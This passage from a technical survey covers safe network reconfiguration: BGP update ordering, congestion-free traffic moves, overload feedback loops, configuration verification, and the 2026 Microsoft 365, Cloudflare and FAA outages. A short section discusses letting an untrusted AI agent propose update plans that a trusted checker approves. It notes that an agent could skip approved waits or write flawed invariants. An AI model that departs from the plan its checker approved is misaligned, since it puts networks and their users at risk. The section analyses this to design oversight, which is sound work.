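These methods assume that a controller can write each rule directly. In a traditional network, where the routers compute their own routes, even a single change to a link's weight can cause a loop. The operator can avoid this by changing the weight in several steps, so that only some of the routers switch routes at each step. Foerster and colleagues cite a proof that such a sequence of weights always exists for a single link, and there are fast algorithms for keeping it short.

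The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is harder to control. Networks use it to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and routers inside a network use it to share what they have learned. Each router picks the best route it has heard of and announces only that one. One command can change what a router announces, which changes what its neighbours choose and announce, and so on until the routers stop changing their choices. This process is called convergence. Vissicchio and Vanbever (2012) found that computing a safe order of BGP changes is intractable in general and that some simple cases have no safe order.

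In *Snowcap*, Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever (2021) simulated a common change on 80 real network layouts to measure how often a poor order causes failures. Before the change, every router exchanged BGP routes with every other; afterwards, one central router, the route reflector, passed routes on to the rest. When the commands ran in random order, 73% of the networks suffered a loop or black hole in at least some runs, and in half of the networks at least 85% of the orders failed. Adding all the new connections before removing the old ones, as is usually advised, was much safer but still caused failures in a quarter of the networks.

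The tool Snowcap searches for a safe order by testing commands in a simulator. When it gets stuck, it looks for the smallest group of commands that still causes the problem. In one example, the operator wants to remove three BGP connections, a, b and c, and add another, d. Snowcap first tries removing a and then b, after which either removing c or adding d would create a loop. It finds that removing c fails even without the first two commands, and that adding d beforehand solves this. It then treats "d, c" as a single step, and the order d, c, a, b works. Solving such groups separately saves a lot of time. In a test with 15 independent groups, Snowcap took less than a second, while trying random orders took more than 30 seconds.

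Snowcap sends one command at a time and waits for the network to converge before sending the next. In a test on a virtual network of six routers, sending 15 commands in a random order, two seconds apart, lost about half of the traffic over 40 seconds. Snowcap's order took about 80 seconds and lost about 2%. This remaining loss occurred because the router software closed a connection whenever it received one of the commands.

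Snowcap's guarantees are weaker while the routers are converging. It can guarantee that packets avoid forbidden paths, such as those that bypass a firewall, but not that they arrive. It checks this by combining all the routes that routers might use during convergence into one graph. The graph may include combinations that never occur, so the check can flag safe changes as unsafe. In one experiment, its results matched simulations in 78.5% of cases, and the other 21.5% were apparently false alarms. It never approved a change that the simulations showed to be unsafe.

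*Taming the transient while reconfiguring BGP* (2023) introduced Chameleon, a later system that closes this gap by also maintaining the invariants during convergence. Schneider's article of the same name explains that each command has a precondition, and that the operator must wait to send the command until the network has converged far enough to meet it. In most experiments, Chameleon computed a plan within a minute and carried it out in a few minutes, which is suitable for planned maintenance but slow for an emergency.

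### Whether an agent should propose the order

Checking an order is often much easier than finding a good one, so an agent could propose an order without anyone having to trust its reasoning. For strong loop freedom, Foerster proves that one test is enough to check a whole round. The test uses a graph with an arrow for the new rule of each router that has already changed, an arrow for the old rule of each router still waiting, and both arrows for each router in the round. The round is safe if and only if the graph contains no loop.

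The test works because a loop leaves each router only once and so uses only one of its arrows. If the drawing contains a loop, some timing of the updates will therefore make all of the loop's rules active at once. For example, putting v4 and v5 of the reversed path in the same round gives an arrow from v4 to v5 and another back. A round of 1,000 routers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the drawing has at most 2,000 arrows, so a computer can search it for loops almost instantly.

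A trusted checker can therefore run this test on each round the agent proposes and return any loop it finds so that the agent can try again. If the checker must approve the plan before anything changes, a bad proposal wastes time but cannot cause a loop. The network also remains loop-free if the agent stalls between two approved rounds.

Loop freedom alone, though, is little reason to use an agent, because an ordinary program can always find a loop-free order by working back from the destination. Synthesis tools handle many other invariants. An agent may be more useful when no order of the original commands is safe and someone has to invent a temporary setting. Schneider and colleagues describe finding such settings as difficult and leave it to future work. The checker would test the agent's temporary setting like any other step.

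The argument for pairing an untrusted planner with a trusted checker depends on several conditions, which do not always hold:

- **The invariants have to be complete.** A checker that looks only for loops will approve a plan that bypasses a firewall. If the agent also writes the invariants, it can make the same mistake in both places.
- **The check has to be cheap.** The drawing works for loops, but other properties may need a more expensive test. The time that McClurg and colleagues' verifier needs can grow exponentially with the length of the invariant.
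- **The check has to cover what happens during the change.** This is a particular problem with BGP. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) points out that existing analyses consider only the stable states before and after convergence, or rely on inaccurate estimates of what happens in between. Foerster's test has a smaller gap: it considers the rules at each instant, so it doesn't rule out that a slow packet visits the same router twice in different rounds.
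- **The model has to match the network.** McClurg and colleagues assume that no switch or link fails during the update. Snowcap's test lost traffic because real router software closed connections that a correct order should have kept open.
- **The agent has to carry out the plan that the checker approved.** If it skips a wait or starts a round before every device has confirmed the last one, the network can enter a state that nobody checked. It is safer to give the approved plan to a simple program that sends the commands and enforces the waits, as Snowcap does.

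A checker's rejections also don't show when the agent should give up. After a hundred rejected proposals, there may be no safe order, or the agent may just not have found one. A complete search like that of McClurg and colleagues can determine which is true, provided it finishes in time.

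## Keeping traffic within capacity while it is moved

Two-phase updates and loop-free update orders control each packet's path but not the total load on a link, so an operator has to prevent overload separately.

### How a correct swap overloads a link

Suppose two links, L1 and L2, can each carry 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). Flow A uses 6 Gbps on L1, and flow B uses 6 Gbps on L2. An operator wants to swap the two flows. Each link has 4 Gbps to spare both before and after the swap.

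The operator could swap them with a two-phase update, but the switches where A and B enter the network will not change at exactly the same time. If B moves first, L1 has to carry 12 units until A leaves, which can take seconds, and it drops the excess once its buffer is full. *Dynamic Scheduling of Network Updates* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2014) cites figures from B4, one of Google's wide-area networks, where changing a rule on a switch took one second at the median and five at the 99th percentile. If A's switch changes four seconds after B's, the excess comes to a gigabyte.

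Moving half of each flow at a time keeps both links within capacity:

| Stage | Highest possible load on either link |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 |
| While the first halves move | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Between the two moves | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| While the second halves move | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| After the change | 6 |

Each move counts as a round because the switches can change in any order within it. Foerster and colleagues describe the formal requirement that the flows on a link must fit within its capacity, whichever of them have already moved. This standard model is meant to prevent sustained overload and leaves out details such as buffer sizes.

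Server groups have the same problem. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests per second, and 850 requests arrive every second. An operator can take one server out for an upgrade, because the other nine can handle 900. If the operator takes out two, the other eight can handle only 800, which is too few even if every request reaches a server with a correct version of the software.

### How much spare capacity is enough

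SWAN, a system for managing traffic on wide-area networks that Hong and colleagues published in 2013, relies on spare link capacity to move traffic without congestion. If every link has a fraction s of its capacity free, the change needs at most ⌈1/s⌉ − 1 steps, where ⌈1/s⌉ is 1/s rounded up.

To see why, let c be the capacity of a link, and suppose it carries at most (1 − s)c in both the old and the new configuration. The operator divides every flow into k equal parts and moves one part of each flow per step. Between steps, the link's load is a weighted average of its old and new loads, so it never exceeds (1 − s)c. During a step, the worst case is that all the arriving parts get there before any departing part has left. The arriving parts make up at most 1/k of the link's new load, or (1 − s)c/k. The link therefore stays within capacity if

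(1 − s)c + (1 − s)c/k ≤ c.

Dividing by c and rearranging gives k ≥ 1/s − 1, and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is ⌈1/s⌉ − 1.

In the two-flow example, s is 0.4. Since 1/0.4 is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, two steps are enough. With s = 0.1, the change takes nine steps, and a link that carries 9 units may have to carry one more during each step, which fills it.

| Free capacity on every link | Steps |
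|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

Changes therefore take longer when an operator runs the links almost full. If a slow switch makes each step take five seconds, nine steps take 45 seconds and 99 take more than eight minutes.

The rule gives an upper limit on the number of steps, and a shorter plan may exist. To find the shortest, SWAN uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to test whether different numbers of steps are enough. Its plans can send traffic over temporary detours that belong to neither the old nor the new configuration. This search alone cannot prove that a change is impossible, because if the test fails for ten steps, eleven might still work. Foerster and colleagues describe a later algorithm that can determine whether a change is possible, if flows can be split and switches have enough memory.

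Without free capacity, there may be no safe plan. If A and B were both size 10, moving even a small part of either could overload a link. A third route would solve this, because A could use it while B moved. The operator could also slow down less important traffic, such as backups, to make room, or leave the flows where they are, since the old configuration already carries both in full. Foerster and colleagues describe methods that choose the new paths and the order of the moves together, which sometimes avoids a change that can't be made safely.

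The derivation assumes that flows can be split in any proportion and do not grow during the change. Packets can arrive out of order when a flow is split. If every flow must stay on a single path, deciding whether a congestion-free plan exists is NP-hard, even for two flows when detours are allowed. A surge in demand can use up the spare capacity partway through the plan.

### Scheduling around slow switches

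A plan with fixed steps has to wait for the slowest switch in each step, and switch speeds vary. Jin and colleagues found that adding a rule to one commodity switch took 3.3 milliseconds when all the rules had the same priority, but up to 18 milliseconds when their priorities were random. When the switch was also busy with other control work, changing the same number of rules took ten times as long at the 99th percentile as at the median.

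The Dionysus system decides the order of moves while the update is running. In one example, each link can carry 10 units and four flows have to move. F2 needs space that F3 will free, and F1 needs space that either F2 or F4 will free. One fixed plan moves F1 after F4, and another moves F1 after F2. Dionysus starts with F3 and F4, moves F2 when F3 has finished, and moves F1 as soon as there is room. The table shows how many units of time each method needs.

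| Time per move | F1 waits for F4 | F1 waits for F2 | Dionysus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves take 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| F4 takes 3, the others 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| F2 takes 3, the others 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Dionysus represents the possible orders as a dependency graph. The graph has three kinds of node: operations, such as adding a rule or moving a flow; resources, such as the free capacity of a link or the free rule memory of a switch; and paths, which group the links and operations that belong to one path. An arrow from a resource to an operation shows how much of the resource the operation needs, and an arrow from an operation to a resource shows how much the operation will free. An arrow from one operation to another means the first must finish before the second begins.

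The scheduler looks for operations whose requirements are met and gives priority to those with the longest chain of operations waiting behind them. When an operation finishes, the scheduler updates the free capacity in the graph and looks again.

Starting each move as soon as it is possible can cause a deadlock. Suppose link L1 has 5 units free, link L2 has none, and three flows of size 5 have to move: P from L2 to L1, Q from L1 to L2, and R from elsewhere to L1. If R goes first, it takes the last space on L1. P then cannot leave L2, so Q cannot leave L1, and the update is stuck. The order P, Q, R works. Dionysus avoids the deadlock by finding groups of operations that depend on one another in a circle, here P and Q, and reserving space for them before it lets R move.

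This method does not prevent every deadlock. Jin and colleagues proved that finding any workable schedule is NP-complete when both link capacity and switch memory are limited, and for some valid targets none exists. When Dionysus gets stuck, it temporarily limits the rate of a few flows, which frees enough capacity to continue. The links then stay within capacity, but some users get less bandwidth than they need.

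In experiments on a small test network and simulations based on two real networks, Dionysus made the median update 53% to 88% faster than earlier methods. The faster updates also reduced congestion and packet loss by more than 40%. These gains depend on accurate figures for the size of each flow. Dionysus can calculate how much rule memory each switch has left only because it adds and removes all the rules itself, so its figure would be wrong if an agent installed rules directly on a switch.

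### Overload that outlasts its cause

SWAN and Dionysus treat demand as given, but an overload can create more demand. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem is gone.

Retries are a common cause of overload that continues after the original fault is repaired. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. A fault briefly slows it down, and a queue builds up until every answer arrives after the user's software has stopped waiting. If the software tries each request up to four times, the 80 requests become 320 attempts per second. Repairing the fault restores the capacity of 100, but the service uses all of it on attempts that the software has already abandoned.

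The service would have to accept fewer than 25 new requests per second to recover without discarding the queue or stopping the retries, because 25 requests with four attempts each already use its full capacity of 100 per second. It therefore cannot recover at 80 requests per second, even though it can run normally at that rate. Without retries, it could recover while accepting 80 new requests per second, because it would clear 20 queued requests per second.

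Automatic failover can cause another loop. In the group of ten servers that receives 850 requests per second, each server handles 85. If one fails, a load balancer shifts its traffic to the other nine, which then handle about 94 each. If a second fails, the other eight receive about 106 each, more than they can handle. If overload makes servers crash, each crash raises the load on the remaining servers, and the whole group can fail.

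Restarting the servers may not help. If three servers return before the others, each would receive 283 requests per second and fail again. Operators have to hold back most of the traffic until nine servers are running, or let it return only as fast as capacity does. In October 2025, an inadvertent configuration change triggered an outage of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for directing web traffic. Microsoft restored traffic gradually during the repair to prevent overload, according to Boston University's notice *RESOLVED* (2025).

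### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A year later, overload spread through the servers that connect users to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Most Exchange Online users could not reach their mailboxes. The outage also disrupted Teams, SharePoint, Copilot and several security products.

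In the final report, published on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows that affected a configuration used by Exchange Online. Under increased load, the defect made the gateway servers unresponsive. Three conditions together triggered it:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the service.
- Teams traffic had shifted to the Exchange Online gateways.
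- North American traffic was at its peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal and writes that it would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

Microsoft's preliminary report, as recounted in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), traces the defect to a July update that passed load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, however, parts of a Windows process competed for the same lock, which only one of them can hold at a time, and this exhausted the server's processor and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

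The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If 14% of the servers are missing and all have equal capacity, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more traffic, even before any arrives from Teams.

When a gateway stopped responding, the service automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones, which then hit the same defect. In under two hours, fewer than a fifth of the servers were still responding. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as they came back. Microsoft acknowledged that its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure.

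The usual ways of withdrawing an update did not work quickly either, because the defect was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour of the affected Windows code.

A backlog of email remained, and such backlogs can take hours or days to clear, according to Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026). Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours, Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026) reports. Retries can prolong an overload, but here they also saved messages that would otherwise have bounced. All queued business email eventually arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. Microsoft declared the incident resolved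 at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, twelve hours after the disruption ended.

Customers received the first notice about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, and Microsoft plans to improve its automated notices by the end of 2026. Other planned repairs extend into 2027, and some have no date yet.

The evidence for the cause is Microsoft's report, which attributes the outage to a software defect and three operating conditions. Speculation in Fortune headlines that week, which linked outages at banks and airlines to AI, is not evidence that an AI agent caused this one. On the first day, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams* (2026) noted that Microsoft had disclosed no evidence of a cyberattack.

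### What an agent must know before it shifts traffic

Draining, or moving traffic away from a server or link, is a routine task that an agent might perform before a repair. The agent has to know whether the destination has enough spare capacity, and it cannot determine this from a single reading of the current load.

Suppose an agent wants to move 1,000 requests per second to a group of 100 servers that can each handle 100. At night the group receives 5,000 requests per second, half its capacity, but the daily peak is 7,500, and maintenance the next day will take out 14 servers. At that day's peak, the remaining 86 servers will have to handle 8,500 requests per second. That leaves room for 100 more, so the group can lose one more server but not two.

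The agent therefore needs to know the expected peak, the maintenance calendar, and any failover that could send more traffic to the same servers. Maintenance has contributed to other outages. In its notice *TM1314397*, Microsoft attributes an earlier failure of Teams in the Asia-Pacific region to increased processor use while planned maintenance had reduced capacity.

An agent also needs to know how clients retry, both before the move and when something goes wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that sees 80 requests per second and a restored capacity of 100 might expect the service to recover by itself. If it knew that clients make up to four attempts, it could limit new requests or turn off the retries. Without that knowledge, it might restart all the servers at once, and the first ones to come back would receive far more traffic than they can handle.

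Even complete records can overstate capacity. Microsoft considers the three conditions normal, so an agent that checked them against the gateways' rated capacity would probably have approved the shift of Teams traffic. But the defect had reduced the load the servers could carry, and the load tests had missed it. An agent can limit this risk by moving a small share of the traffic first, as in a canary deployment, and watching how the servers respond before it moves more. This works only if the test load resembles the peak load. The Microsoft gateways had run without trouble for months until all three conditions coincided.

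When traffic must move between links, an agent can choose which link to empty and have a planner such as SWAN or Dionysus calculate the size of each step. The planner still needs accurate capacities and demands.

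## Checking a change before it is made, and how far checking scales

Operators can check a change before any device receives it, whether an engineer, a script or an agent wrote it. They use a verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether a configuration satisfies stated invariants. The verifier takes the network's layout, the configuration and the invariants, and returns either a pass or a counterexample, such as the path a packet could take to a forbidden destination.

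*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-plane verification, which examines the forwarding rules on the switches, from control-plane verification, which predicts the rules that routers would compute from their configuration files. In a software-defined network, a verifier can examine the controller's planned rules directly, but in a traditional network it must first predict the rules the routers will compute.

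### Following groups of packets

A verifier cannot try every possible packet, because the five header fields that firewalls usually match on total 104 bits, allowing about 2 × 10³¹ headers. Header space analysis (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) instead tracks groups of headers. It represents each group as a string of 0s, 1s and xs, where x stands for either bit value, so 01x covers both 010 and 011.

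Three-bit headers are enough to model the firewall change in which filter F2 starts to help F1. The first two bits give the sender's group (00 for Unknown, 01 for Guest, 10 for Student, 11 for Faculty), and the last bit is 1 for SSH. The policy requires the network to block SSH packets from Unknown and Guest senders (0x1, where x matches either bit) and let all other packets out. The verifier starts at the ingress switch I with xxx, which covers all eight headers, and splits this set according to each switch's rules.

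| | New configuration | I has changed, F2 has not |
|---|---|---|
| I sends to F1 | 00x | 00x |
| I sends to F2 | 01x | 01x |
| I sends to F3 | 1xx | 1xx |
| F1 lets through | 000 | 000 |
| F2 lets through | 010 | 01x |
| F3 lets through | 1xx | 1xx |
| Forbidden packets that get out | None | 011 |

The new configuration lets out exactly the packets that the policy allows. In the half-finished state, guests' SSH packets also get out, and the verifier returns the header 011 and the path through I and F2. The verifier can check a transient state in the same way as a final one, but someone has to request the check.

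VeriFlow, a tool from the same period, sits between a controller and its switches and checks each rule before it reaches a switch. It groups packets into classes, where every switch treats all packets in a class alike. A new rule usually affects only a few classes, so VeriFlow rechecks only those, typically in less than a millisecond.

### Predicting what routers will do

Batfish, the best-known control-plane verifier, translates each vendor's configuration files into a common model and simulates the exchange of routes between routers until the network converges. It then analyses the resulting forwarding rules. Each result holds for one environment, meaning one set of working links and one set of routes announced by outside networks.

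Minesweeper, which Beckett, Gupta, Mahajan and Walker introduced in 2017, covers many environments at once. It expresses the network as a formula N, which is true of every stable routing outcome, and the invariant as a formula P. A constraint solver then looks for values that make

N ∧ ¬P

true, in other words a possible outcome that violates the invariant. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the invariant holds in every environment that N describes.

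Suppose a router can reach a destination through provider A or provider B and prefers A, and the invariant is that traffic always leaves through A. A simulation in which both providers announce the destination will show no violation, but the solver will return the case in which only B announces it. If the operator intended B as a backup, the invariant was too strict, but if B must never carry this traffic, the router needs a filter.

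### What makes checking expensive

The number of environments grows very quickly with the number of neighbouring networks. If each of 20 neighbours may or may not announce a given prefix (a block of addresses that routers treat as one destination), there are more than a million combinations for that prefix alone. Each announcement also has attributes that influence which routes the routers choose, and these add further combinations.

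Link failures multiply the cases again. The number of ways in which exactly k of n links can fail is

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!).

NetVerify's *The practice of network verification in Alibaba global WAN* reports that the company's wide-area network had around 1,000 links at an earlier stage. The table uses an assumed simulation time of one second per case.

| Links that fail | Cases | Time to simulate them all |
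|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | Nearly 6 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | More than 5 years |

Transient states during an update multiply the number of cases to check. If a round updates ten devices, each can have its old or new settings, which gives 1,024 combinations. Checking all of them with up to two failed links means about 512 million cases. With a two-phase update, the preservation theorem reduces the 1,024 combinations to two, the old and new configurations, for properties of single packet paths.

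A constraint solver doesn't have to try the cases one by one, but its formulas become hard to solve as networks grow, and such tools have often been able to handle only a few hundred devices. Researchers have found several other ways to reduce the work.

An incremental check reuses earlier results. VeriFlow does this for single rules, and Hoyan, the verifier for Alibaba's wide-area network, does it for whole changes. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hoyan builds a model of the live network in advance each day, then applies only the new commands to it, without rereading every router's configuration. Hoyan also groups routes and flows that the routers treat alike, which cuts the number of flows to simulate by a factor of about 100.

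Local contracts split a network-wide check into a small check for each switch. Microsoft's datacenters have a regular layout, so the company can derive each switch's contract, the routes it should hold, from its position. For example, a switch at the top of a rack should have a default route through every switch directly above it. If all the switches meet their contracts, packets can reach every rack. The checks for 10,000 switches can run in parallel, without a consistent snapshot of the whole network.

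Modular verification, the subject of *CB-VER* (2026), extends this idea to routing protocols. An engineer states what routes each part of the network may pass to its neighbours, and the tool checks each part assuming the others comply. These statements are hard to write for a network that has grown irregularly. Yuan and colleagues give this as one reason an earlier modular method would be hard to apply at Alibaba.

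Distributed verification spreads one simulation over many servers. Hoyan divides the input routes into 100 subsets, simulates them separately and combines the results. *S2* (2025) describes a distributed verifier, based on Batfish, that also divides up the prefixes so that each server needs less memory.

| System | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyan on one server | Over 2,000 routers | More than 30 minutes for routes |
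| Hoyan on ten servers | Over 2,000 routers | 6.6 minutes for routes, 3.6 for traffic |
| Hoyan on ten servers | On the order of 10,000 routers | 25 minutes for routes |
| S2 | 10,000 routers, a billion routes | Under 2 hours |

The one-server version of Hoyan ran out of memory on the larger network. Adding servers helps less and less, because some subsets take four seconds and others more than two minutes. Each of these times also covers only one environment, so even ten fast servers could not simulate every pair of link failures this way. Hoyan has separate methods for checking that a property survives up to k failures.

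### The largest deployment

Hoyan is the largest production deployment that operators described in detail in 2025 and 2026. S2 handled more routers, but it was a prototype that its developers tested on real and synthetic datacenter layouts. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) first described Hoyan, which was the first reported large-scale use of configuration verification on a global wide-area network. By the end of 2024, that network had more than 2,000 routers, millions of prefixes and billions of flows.

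Each week, Hoyan checks around ten changes that engineers submit and around a hundred that automated systems submit through a programming interface. An agent could use the same interface. Yuan and colleagues report that the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%. The two figures come from periods several years apart, and the network changed a great deal in between, so Hoyan may not account for the whole drop. They also report that Hoyan catches on the order of ten risky changes a year. Of the risky changes caught in 2024, 37.5% contained incorrect commands, such as a mistyped router name, and 34.4% had a flawed plan.

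Another 15.6% were correct changes that would have exposed an old mistake. In one case, operators wanted to move traffic onto Alibaba's new wide-area network. They had prepared two routers with a rule that rejected all routes from the new network and a second rule that accepted the route they needed. The change would delete the first rule, but someone had left the second off one of the routers. This had no effect while the first rule was in place, but after the change the router would have sent its traffic on a detour and overloaded a link. An engineer or agent who reviewed only the proposed commands would have found no mistake.

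### Checking that nothing else changes

Most verifiers check a single configuration, usually the new one. This works well for lasting rules such as "block SSH from outside". But when an engineer moves some traffic from one path to another, most of the requirement is that everything else stays the same. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studied a backbone network with about a million classes of traffic, and nobody could list the correct path for each.

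Relational verification compares the old and new configurations. Let p_old(c) and p_new(c) be the paths of traffic class c before and after the change, S the set of classes that should move, and r(c) the path that the engineer wants for a class in S. The requirement is then:

- p_new(c) = r(c) for every c in S
- p_new(c) = p_old(c) for every other c

The second line covers all the traffic the engineer doesn't know about, so the length of the specification depends on the size of the change, not the size of the network.

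Xu and colleagues describe a change that took engineers three weeks. They wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B. Their first attempt moved no traffic, because routers in B advertised their routes with a high preference that A's engineers did not know about. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error also moved other traffic that should have stayed. The third corrected the error, but the engineers then noticed that the original traffic was still passing through another group of routers in B, so they needed a fourth attempt to complete the change.

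Both faults were present in the second attempt. The engineers had compared the paths before and after by hand, found 46 groups of traffic whose paths differed, and noticed only one of the faults. With about ten lines of specification, the researchers' tool, Rela, reported 15 groups that violated the intended path and 24 that violated "no change", which revealed both faults at once.

Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of the high-risk changes that engineers planned over about seven months. Half of them needed only one statement, because they were not supposed to affect traffic. The checks took under 20 minutes for four out of five changes and 150 minutes for the slowest. Simulating the old and new networks took another 140 minutes.

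A relational check doesn't test whether the old configuration was right, so it will miss an existing fault that the change leaves in place. It also flags harmless side effects. In the first attempt above, all 17 changed groups were either harmless or caused by simulator errors, and the researchers added an exception to the specification. An exception that is too broad will also permit real damage, so somebody has to review each exception.

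The "no change" clause is easy to leave out. At Alibaba, an operator wanted to move a list of IPv6 prefixes to a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that they would move, but warned that the links to the new provider would be overloaded. The reason emerged only when the operator required all other routes to stay the same, and Hoyan found that every other IPv6 prefix would move too. The operator had typed `ip-prefix` where the router expected `ipv6-prefix`, which made that vendor's routers accept all IPv6 prefixes by default.

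### The Cloudflare outage of February 2026

The same kind of check can protect a database. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lets customers bring their own IP addresses and announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove blocks of these addresses, called prefixes, by hand when customers wanted them taken off the service. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the company wrote a cleanup job to replace this risky manual step. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) points out that this job, though meant to improve reliability, contributed to the outage.

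The job was supposed to request only the prefixes waiting for deletion. Its request included the `pending_delete` filter but gave it no value. The server applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it returned every customer prefix. The job treated the whole list as prefixes to delete.

It began at 17:56 UTC and withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes before an engineer stopped it at 18:46. Services that used those addresses became unreachable. Many customers could restore their own prefixes, but the job had also deleted settings on Cloudflare's servers for about 300 prefixes, and engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03. Laravel (2026), which runs a hosting service on Cloudflare's network, reported about three and a quarter hours of disruption.

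Cloudflare had tested the code, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take and did not cover a job that changed customers' data by itself. The mock data in the test environment was also not realistic enough to expose the bug.

A verifier that examined router configurations would probably have accepted each withdrawal, because withdrawing a prefix is a normal operation. A relational check on the job's list would have stopped the outage before the first deletion. Let M be the set of prefixes that customers have asked to remove and D the set that the job is about to delete. The check is simply

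D ⊆ M.

D contained every customer prefix, so the check would have failed. The check has to run each time the job builds its list, because a code reviewer can't know what the list will contain. M must also come from an independent source. If the checker had sent the same faulty request, it would have received the same faulty list, and the check would have passed. Cloudflare's server keeps pending deletions in a separate table, which a checker could read directly.

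Cloudflare plans to define the format of such requests more strictly. Rejecting an empty value would also have prevented this outage, but it would not catch a well-formed request for the wrong prefixes. The company also plans a circuit breaker that stops withdrawals when they happen too fast or affect too many prefixes. That would limit the damage from many kinds of error, though some customers would lose service before it tripped. The subset check works no matter how the wrong list arose, including when an agent leaves a filter empty in a tool call.

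### How a change can pass and still fail

Passing a check means only that the model of the network satisfies the listed invariants, and the list may be incomplete. In an example from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a policy forbids a network to announce any address in a block of 65,536 private addresses. A configuration that blocks exactly those addresses passes, but so does one that blocks a range 256 times as large, including legitimate routes.

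The model can also be wrong. Hoyan compares its predictions with the live network every day. Over six months, Yuan and colleagues traced more than half of the discrepancies to faulty monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated record of the links, which gave Hoyan an inaccurate picture of the network. Other errors came from differences between vendors. In one case, Hoyan predicted that a router would split traffic over two links with equal costs, but the router sent all of it over one because its vendor, unlike others, treated the cost of certain routes as zero. The team found 16 such differences that Hoyan had not modelled, including whether a router accepts or rejects routes when it has no policy for them.

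Most operators don't have a large team to maintain a model, as Alibaba does. Krentsel and colleagues surveyed 30 network engineers and found that two-thirds had heard of network verification but only 30% had tried to use it. Of those who knew the tools, 74% said a main barrier was that the tools didn't support features they needed. At Google, the researchers' employer, several years of attempts to use Batfish on a global network failed. In 2025 the researchers tried Batfish on 1,500 production configurations, and it could not fully read any of them.

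Bugs in the routers' software are harder still to catch, because a model describes how the software should behave. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case in which one vendor's router sent an unusual but valid BGP message and another vendor's software crashed while reading it, causing a partial outage. A verifier that modelled both routers according to the standard would have approved the configuration.

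### Running the real router software

Emulation avoids the hand-written model. The operator runs the vendors' actual router software on ordinary servers, connects the copies by virtual links and applies the proposed change. Krentsel and colleagues wait until the emulated routers settle, extract their forwarding rules and pass these to the part of Batfish that analyses packets. Their prototype could check configurations that Batfish could not read, and it found errors in Batfish's model. Starting the emulated network takes a few minutes to tens of minutes, but later changes take effect much faster.

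Like a simulation, an emulation covers one environment at a time, so it complements constraint solving, which covers many environments but depends on the model. An emulation also tests only one of the possible timings of events, and it reproduces the software but not the physical hardware that the software runs on.

Emulating large networks used to take too many computing resources to be practical. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues aim to run unmodified router software with about the same resources as a simulator. Emulation already helps operators diagnose problems. In *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches*, Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026) report that operators of one production network used an emulator to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in a year. The operators were already investigating these issues, so the figure does not show how many an emulator would have caught beforehand.

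### The air traffic ground stop of November 2026

An incompatibility between devices can stay hidden through years of testing. On 13 November 2026, a technician installed a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, during a routine replacement of copper lines with fibre. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds that this installation triggered the failure that followed. The new device made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies*, and these attempts destabilised older equipment across the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled nearly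 10,000 flights during the ground stop and its aftermath.

The parties explain the flood differently. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the fibre line had a fault nobody knew about, that the technician kept going when the device would not configure properly, and that this set off the flood over a backup copper line (Great Bend Post, *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop*, 2026). L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says the device worked exactly as configured and is not a router. These accounts may all be partly true, since two devices can each follow their configuration and still be incompatible.

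A model of correct routing would probably not have predicted the flood. An emulation might have, but only if the testers had combined the new device with the old routers, a faulty main line and a working backup. Bedford said three elements had to coincide. Older equipment may also have no software image that an emulator can run.

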